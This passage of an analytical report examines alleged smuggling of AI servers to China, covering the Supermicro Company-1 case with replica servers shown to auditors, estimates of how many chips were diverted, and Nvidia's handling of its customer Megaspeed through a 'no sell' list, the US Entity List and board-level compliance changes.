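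| December 2025 | A BIS officer inspected the goods | Sun staged replicas again and posed as an employee of Company-1's law firm |

The compliance team also asked about Company-1's sales and operations. The defendants allegedly drafted false answers over encrypted messaging and pressed some of the team to authorise shipments, according to CRN. Chang helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. So the team seems to have asked the right question, about capacity, but relied on documents that the defendants could write.

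The August audit would have been the easiest to fix with a different method. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people, forklift operators and a 20-seat shuttle bus to move the replicas into place, while a member of Supermicro's compliance staff was away at entertainment paid for by Company-1. This was a large operation, but far cheaper than a working data centre, and it would have failed if the auditor had asked to see 30 of the servers running.

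The result should have worried Supermicro even if every box had held a real server. AI servers lose value quickly, so a company that buys them to rent out wants to start renting them soon. If the 2,107 units were eight-chip servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, Company-1 needed about 21 megawatts to run them, but they were in warehouses. OBON, if it is Company-1, had announced only a small data centre in Bangkok in May 2024. An honest neocloud might store a few hundred machines until a building was ready, but it could have said which building they were for.

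It is unclear why BIS asked for the hold in August. Someone at Supermicro may have passed on doubts, since the request came within days of the audit, or BIS may already have been investigating. The Department of Justice says servers worth at least $510 million had already gone to China that spring, before the request.

The December visit shows how difficult a government inspection can be. The officer came to check servers that prosecutors say were already in China. Sun allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and the warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded it. An inspector who relied on the stickers could not have told the replicas from real servers. Supermicro (2026) maintains that the schemes deceived federal authorities as well as its own compliance team.

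### What the three defendants say

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will cooperate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027.

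Sun's guilty plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't settle what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the court moved the trial from November 2026 after Liaw's lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that it could produce documents useful to the defence. Tom's Hardware reported that Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty.

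### Supermicro's own investigation

The internal investigation that Supermicro finished in August 2026 covered Company-1's purchases and those of "a selection" of other customers who bought restricted products. Supermicro announced at the time that the investigation had cleared its current senior management. That group excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice-president and board member until the day prosecutors unsealed the charges. Supermicro also reported that it had found nothing to cast doubt on its financial statements, and that its compliance staff had acted in good faith.

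Supermicro did not say how many employees it had dismissed, or how they had broken company policy or its code of conduct. It has carried out some of the independent directors' recommendations for its compliance programme, and they will oversee the rest, according to udn's *Supermicro宣布完成獨立調查以及出口合規機制的強化*. Outsiders still can't tell whether auditors now have to see servers running, or whether salespeople can still choose the auditor.

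Not all outsiders were satisfied. Mark Newman of the research firm Bernstein summed up the announcement for Gerut as "nothing to see here". The announcement did not mention the grand jury subpoena or the events in Taiwan, where authorities had detained four Supermicro employees a month earlier.

The Taiwan sales are the more serious omission. Supermicro had inspected that buyer's site and approved the order, but the coast guard reportedly came across the exports, and prosecutors built the case. Supermicro's later cooperation helped the authorities, but there is no sign that its own audits had found the servers missing. However, the directors set out to examine what the indictment described and could not inspect every customer in five months.

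This was also the second such review to find little. In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, a board member led an inquiry that included 11 export transactions. She reported finding no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round export controls or knew of possible diversion (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*). Prosecutors allege that Company-1 was making its purchases at the time.

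The 2024 inquiry examined whether each shipment was lawful when it left. A sale to a Southeast Asian company would usually pass that test, because the alleged crime concerned where the servers went next. It is not public whether any of the 11 shipments went to Company-1. The inquiry also recommended replacing the chief financial officer immediately, but he was still in the job 20 months later, so it seems reasonable to wait and see whether the new recommendations are followed.

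In an earlier case, Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. The goods had gone through a distributor in Dubai on six occasions between 2001 and 2003, and the company paid about $455,000 in penalties to three agencies. It had set up an export control programme before the government brought charges. Prosecutors now allege a similar pattern, in which a lawful buyer in a third country passes goods on to a forbidden one, but the sums are thousands of times larger.

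Two further disputes are open:

- Shareholders allege that a business-development executive who left in April 2026 must have known of the diversion, according to ServerNews' *Акционеры подали иск против Supermicro*. Supermicro denies that the executive had a role in allocating chips, and the claim is unproven.
- Singapore's home affairs ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation to an investigation there, as Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reported. Supermicro says it has been responsive.

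### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips, and the available figures measure different things. C4ADS, the nonprofit that mapped Megaspeed's owners, searched official records for chips mentioned by name. It found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records, bought by universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments in trade data that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

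The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in about three months. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate the total for 2024, largely from reported smuggling cases and signs of resale inside China.

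| Source | Period | Estimate | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, government records | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million | Misses any purchase whose record doesn't name the chip |
| C4ADS, trade data | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million | Misses goods with a false or vague description |
| Financial Times | About three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | Covers only the deals its reporters could trace |
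| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a middle estimate of 140,000 | Depends on how far reported cases represent the rest |
| US prosecutors, Company-1 only | Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million | An allegation that no trial has tested |

C4ADS's two figures add up to about $15 million, and the organisation says they almost certainly understate the total. The Company-1 case suggests how large the gap is, because prosecutors allege that one buyer diverted more than 30 times that $15 million in a few weeks. The short seller Culper's figure for Chinese demand is larger still, but it isn't a count of smuggled chips.

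At $250,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought 5,000 to 10,000 servers, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 chips. Prosecutors don't say how many of these went to China. If nearly all of them did, this one customer's chips over two years would equal roughly 30% to 60% of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for all of 2024.

The estimates can't be turned into a failure rate for the sellers' checks, because no supplier publishes how many buyers it audits or how many fail. They do suggest where to send auditors. If a few very large buyers account for much of the smuggling, a maker could address much of the risk by asking its 20 fastest-growing customers in the region to switch on a sample of machines. But investigators are more likely to notice large cases, so small buyers may account for a larger share than the estimates suggest.

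Audits would be much less effective against those small buyers. C4ADS's 50 shipments averaged about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server. An order of that size is far below the eight servers that trigger an inspection at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, and a maker that sold through a distributor might not know who bought the machine.

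## Who can stop a sale: the Megaspeed case

Checking a buyer achieves little unless someone at the supplier can refuse the order when the buyer fails the check. Nvidia has published almost nothing about who can do this, but in late 2026 federal agencies, journalists and congressional committees revealed much about how it handled one customer, Megaspeed, its largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Nvidia had Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list for 17 months before the US government blacklisted the company, but Nvidia hardware kept reaching Megaspeed during that time. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers, and prosecutors have not announced charges against it.

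### How a supplier refuses a customer

The first warning may come from an analyst who can't trace a buyer's owner, an engineer who has visited a site with too little power, or BIS asking for records about the buyer. The export compliance team then holds the order while it asks questions, and a senior person decides whether to release the order, refuse it or refuse the customer altogether.

At Nvidia, the person who could stop a sale was apparently Tim Teter, the general counsel, who oversees compliance. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Teter had added Megaspeed to the "no sell" list, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

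A compliance team that can pause an order but can't refuse it will mostly just delay the sale. Supermicro's compliance staff twice paused shipments to Company-1, the buyer in the $2.5 billion smuggling case, and both times the shipments resumed.

Nvidia's team was also small, with about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees working on global trade compliance, according to a New York Times investigation carried in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The New York Times also calculated that Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding this team, though it estimated the compliance spending from job listings and LinkedIn profiles. Server makers do some of Nvidia's checking for it, so the headcount understates the effort, but three dozen people can't look closely at many customers.

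A large order, however, gives a supplier a reason to approve the buyer. Senator Cotton (2025), an Arkansas Republican, wrote to the commerce secretary that Megaspeed's purchases had come to nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales the year before. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so 2% would be about $2.3 billion. An analyst who wanted to refuse Megaspeed would have been asking Nvidia to give up that much revenue because of a doubt. People would notice the missing revenue within a quarter but would never see the harm that a correct refusal had prevented.

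Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and he argued that AI servers were too big and heavy to smuggle. Taiwanese prosecutors later quoted a text message in which one of the accused in the Flying Tiger case asked for a forklift. Huang's statements probably made employees less willing to report suspected smuggling that year, since they would have been contradicting him.

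### From 7Road to Nvidia Cloud Partner

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. In 2023, about five months after the US chip controls began, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who also uses the name Huang Le and is not related to Jensen Huang. In November 2023, that company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed* (2025).

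BIS's rule on Chinese-owned buyers also took effect in November 2023. The two events may be unrelated, since 7Road had sold its stake months before. Still, a seller that saw a Singaporean take over a formerly Chinese company that month had good reason to ask why.

Alice Huang stayed on as an executive after the sale. She called herself chief executive on LinkedIn, but Nvidia told the Times in late 2025 that she was a sales executive. Jensen Huang's travel schedule for July 2025 listed her as "Megaspeed chairwoman", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Nvidia's staff seem not to have agreed on who ran one of their largest customers in the region, which is one of the first things a know-your-customer check should establish.

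In 2024 Megaspeed committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year. Also in 2024, Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its whole business as collateral. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites Financial Times reports that Apex made this loan and that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an Nvidia cloud partner. If Megaspeed did use the relationship that way, Nvidia knew about the Alibaba connection from the start and counted it in Megaspeed's favour. That was defensible in 2023, because a neocloud needs customers and BIS had not yet claimed that it could control the renting of chips to Chinese companies outside China.

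### The government's inquiry and the "no sell" list

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It and the Justice Department described the next steps in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The table adds later events from the other accounts cited in this section.

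| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens its inquiry |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia adds Megaspeed to its "no sell" list |
| Soon afterwards | BIS agents and Singapore police inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang |
| August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over, reportedly after asking Commerce to pause |
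| October 2025 to February 2026 | More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reaches Speedmatrix |
| November 2026 | The public learns of the "no sell" listing, and the government blacklists Megaspeed |

Jensen Huang testified that he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since some time in 2024. Nvidia kept supplying the company until the following June. A company under investigation hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but under BIS's guidance, a supplier that learns of an investigation should review the customer again before shipping more.

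Huang also testified that Teter made the listing after Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Judging by the dates, Nvidia probably tried to inspect after the government asked for records in May, then stopped selling in June after Megaspeed refused some of the visits. If so, the listing was a quick and sensible response, but it took a letter from investigators to prompt it.

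Outsiders didn't know about the listing. When Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary in October 2025, relying on the Times, he said Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysian and Singaporean officials began cracking down. Nvidia had already blocked the company four months earlier.

### What the purchase figures count

Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases differ widely because they measure different things. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* gives $2 billion both as the amount Megaspeed had spent and as the amount it had promised to spend.

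| Figure | What it counts | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Megaspeed's commitment, as of mid-2024, to buy chips over the next year | A promise to buy can change |
| $4.6 billion | About 136,000 chips in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, from 2023 to November 2025 | It includes only those two countries |
| $787 million | At least 17,544 chips that entered Malaysia in November 2025 | It covers one month and may overlap with the $4.6 billion |
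| More than $800 million | Hardware sent to Speedmatrix between October 2025 and February 2026 | It probably includes the $787 million |

The $4.6 billion figure is the best guide to what Megaspeed received. C4ADS gives the same total but takes it from press reports, so it isn't independent confirmation. Megaspeed's internal records list $13.3 billion of deals, but that total doesn't measure purchases.

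The customs total also shows why officials worried about capacity. An eight-chip server of the kinds Megaspeed imported draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts, so 136,000 chips would need about 170 to 240 megawatts before cooling. Data centres that large are hard to hide and have power contracts that a supplier can ask to see. Bloomberg compared the imports with the data centres it could identify and found that they didn't match. Some of the chips could have been in storage or in buildings that Megaspeed hadn't disclosed, so the mismatch doesn't show how many were missing.

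### What a seller could have seen at the first order

BIS had not yet published its May 2025 red flags when Megaspeed first ordered, but its older advice already told sellers to be wary of customers with little business background. Several facts were available by the end of 2023:

- Megaspeed had separated from its Chinese parent only that year, after the chip controls began.
- It had changed hands twice within months, once through a British Virgin Islands company and once through a shell company.
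- Its founder was little known in the AI and hardware industries.
- It had $5.7 million in cash, so the $2 billion it promised to spend the next year was about 350 times what it had in the bank.
- One of its main attractions as a partner was its relationship with a large Chinese technology company.

Together, these facts should have led a supplier to ask who was really paying, and on whose behalf, even though each has an innocent explanation. Corporate groups often sell subsidiaries, and a neocloud can pay for chips with its customers' deposits.

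Other signs appeared later. Cotton's letter, which draws on the Times's reporting, mentions near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia, executives based mostly in China, and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found chips still in boxes. A reporter who visited the Singapore office on a weekday in 2025 found only two employees, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The near-empty offices are weak evidence because few people work in a neocloud's head office. The boxed chips are stronger evidence, like the warehouses in the Company-1 case.

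In spring 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the company checked whether customers had enough power for their chips, where they were incorporated, who was backing them and whether they had Chinese owners. On paper, Megaspeed could have passed the checks on incorporation and ownership, since it was a Singapore company with a Singaporean owner. The questions that mattered were about power and backers, and Nvidia has not published the answers it received.

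Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group defended Nvidia, telling the Times that it was making its best efforts in an industry "where checking the box was sufficient" and that regulators have to spell out what they want. BIS had indeed set no minimum age, revenue or cash balance for a buyer. But Megaspeed was the biggest customer in its region, and its size alone justified more than a routine check.

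### What Nvidia and Megaspeed say

Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and accounted for all the chips on site. It said Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe* reports that Huang said in an October 2026 interview that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. Nvidia called Megaspeed a typical regional cloud customer and said investigators had debunked the smuggling allegations the year before.

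Megaspeed similarly says that inspections by Nvidia and by US and Malaysian authorities found no evidence of illegal transfers. In November 2026 it added that it had cooperated with BIS and had hired an American law firm to lead a full count of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. This doesn't quite contradict Huang's testimony about blocked inspections, because Megaspeed could have let in the government's inspectors and turned away Nvidia's.

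Two Bloomberg reports are harder to reconcile with a complete count. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia had disclosed to the US government fell about 50,000 chips short. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* notes that Bloomberg also found evidence of restricted Blackwell chips in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang.

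Huang's claim could still have been sincere, because inspectors can only check for chips they know about. If Nvidia checked the racks against its own sales records, and those records left out chips that Megaspeed got through other companies, its staff could have found every chip on their list while tens of thousands of others were somewhere else. If the 50,000 chips are among the 136,000 in the customs data, the list would have left out more than a third of that total. Even an accurate count would be out of date once someone moved a rack.

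Nvidia's description of Megaspeed as an ordinary customer is harder to defend, because Nvidia had by then been refusing to sell to it for 16 months. A supplier may reasonably stop selling to a customer without proof of wrongdoing, and the export rules encourage it to. But if it stopped because it couldn't complete its inspections, it should not tell reporters that the matter is closed.

By December Nvidia's position had shifted. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang conceded to the senators that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. He testified that Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating it and its affiliates.

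### How $800 million got past the list

Nvidia says it cut off all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Times found in shipping records that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware went to Speedmatrix after that. Most of the entries listed Blackwell chips. The Times gave Nvidia some of the records, and Nvidia has not explained them. Teter responded publicly that the "voluntary block remains in place".

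The hardware may have come through another seller. Records that Reuters examined for July 2025, a month after the block, include an $804 million order from Speedmatrix to Aivres for 249 Blackwell modules. If each module is a rack of 72 chips, a standard size for that generation, the price was about $44,850 a chip. The 17,544 chips in the November customs data were worth about $787 million, about the same per chip, and would fill 244 such racks. These similarities don't prove that the goods are the same, or even that the Aivres order went through.

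If they are the same goods, Nvidia could truthfully say it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, because it had sold the racks, or the parts for them, to an established partner that then resold them. A "no sell" list that covers only the supplier's direct sales does little when the supplier sells most of its chips through other companies. To work, the list has to apply to every server maker and distributor, cover the customer's subsidiaries by name, and come with a rule that partners must name the end user before the supplier releases chips. Nvidia's approved list for Asia, which came a year later, seems closer to this.

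The listing was also private, so a rival chip designer or a reseller that had never dealt with Megaspeed had no way of learning that Nvidia had dropped it. Suppliers have understandable reasons for keeping such lists private, including the risk that a customer will sue. But Nvidia knew the most about Megaspeed, and it kept that information from everyone except perhaps the government.

### The Entity List

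On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, to the Entity List. Officials will apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for sales to them, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Unlike Nvidia's list, the Entity List is public and binds every seller, so a server maker can't fill the order that Nvidia refused.

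Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, doubts that the listing changes much. The department left out a designation known as Footnote 4, which extends the restrictions to more goods made abroad with American technology, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the gap would concern weaker chips. The new country controls had also required licences for Malaysia and Singapore since 19 November, so for advanced chips the listing mainly made a probable licence refusal nearly certain.

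The timing drew more criticism. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the department still had to explain why it took so long. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Megaspeed wasn't yet on the list and asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Alibaba says it will challenge the listing of Apex.

### The general counsel's two jobs

Teter decided which customers to refuse, and he also represented Nvidia to the officials investigating one of Nvidia's customers. In late summer 2025 he called Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, to ask whether the bureau was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Bloomberg reported the call, citing unnamed people, in an article that Hindustan Times ran as *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Teter also contacted BIS's investigators directly, and one declined to meet him. In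 the following weeks BIS required its staff to go through Kessler before asking Nvidia for anything, a restriction that reportedly applied to no other company.

BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement. Nvidia says Teter wanted to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the account relies on unnamed officials.

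In January 2026 Teter was also arguing with officials over the terms for selling H200 chips to China. According to Semafor, whose report Freedom Bunker reposted, officials wanted sellers to identify cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. Company lawyers often argue for lighter rules, but it is awkward for Teter to argue against vetting customers while also deciding whether they pass.

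### A possible conflict of interest

In November 2026 Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. The Korea Times reported that he testified he had not told the board or the government about the relationship. He has said he does not believe he gave her confidential information.

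The relationship bears on who can refuse a sale if it affected any decision about Megaspeed. By Huang's account it didn't affect the listing, because Teter made that decision and Huang heard of it only later. The Times found a meeting with Alice Huang on his schedule for July 2025, a month after the block, but couldn't establish that it took place. Companies usually have an executive with this kind of conflict declare it and leave decisions about the customer to others. Huang hadn't declared it, so Nvidia's staff couldn't take that precaution. According to Nvidia, Teter didn't know of the relationship when he called Kessler.

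### Senator Warren's questions

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had asked about the board's role months before the scandal. Her letter of 1 June 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee, went to Teter and to Brooke Seawell, who chaired the board's audit committee. Besides asking whether that committee had reviewed Nvidia's customer checks since the Supermicro indictment, she asked whether:

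- it agreed that diversion worth billions of dollars was a material risk to Nvidia
- it had commissioned an independent evaluation of export compliance, for example from outside auditors
- it had received any records to support executives' public claims that there was "no evidence" of diversion, and if so, which ones.

The question about records is the most pointed, because a company can lack evidence just by not looking for it. When Warren wrote, Megaspeed had been on the "no sell" list for a year, which Teter knew but she did not.

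She asked Huang much the same question at the December hearing: whether chips were being diverted when he denied it in November 2025. He answered that, based on its investigations at the time, Nvidia did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any. Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors. In her opening statement, transcribed in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), she said that he could have counted every chip only "with his eyes closed", since some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai.

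Huang's defence was that the chips went astray far down the chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". This fairly describes how Nvidia sells in general, but it is a weak answer about Megaspeed, an official partner that Nvidia says it inspected several times. Huang's denial in November 2025 was about diversion in general. By then US prosecutors and Singapore police had already brought smuggling cases involving Nvidia's chips, so the state of Nvidia's inquiry into one customer can't justify his denial.

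### The new board committee

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, which will meet at least once a quarter and can hire outside experts. Its chair is Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice-chair of Goldman Sachs who joined the board in July and had served on the audit committee, according to Mint's *Who is Suzanne Nora Johnson* (2026). The other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams report to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily operations.

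Nvidia did not say that the committee could block a sale. A body that meets quarterly couldn't review individual orders, since Nvidia's revenue now exceeds a billion dollars a day. The committee could more usefully decide who may refuse a customer and require a report whenever someone overrules them. It could also ask each quarter for a list of blocked customers and check whether any chips had still reached them. That check would have exposed the Speedmatrix shipments.

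Until then Nvidia had no chief compliance officer, and the general counsel was responsible for compliance. When Nvidia announced the new post, it planned for the officer to report to the board's nominating and governance committee. On 30 November it changed the plan so that the officer will report to Huang and the board. A chief security officer and a vice-president for national security will also report to Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked why it had changed the plan.

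Adrian Balfour of the advisory firm Envorso told Reuters that compliance officers normally report to both the chief executive and the board. He thinks the important question is which of them can hire and fire the officer and set the pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, expects the post to be "more ceremonial than substantive" (Singh, *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*). Alex Jacquez of the think tank Groundwork Collaborative had already asked how much of the board committee was "theater".

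Busenbark's verdict is early, since Nvidia hasn't hired anyone yet. Balfour's question is more useful because its answer will determine how much the officer can do. The job covers export controls, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks*, so the officer would presumably take over the "no sell" list from Teter. If Huang could dismiss the officer without the board's approval, the officer would think hard before adding a customer worth $2 billion a year to that list. Giving only the board the power to dismiss the officer would keep a refusal from putting the officer's job at risk.
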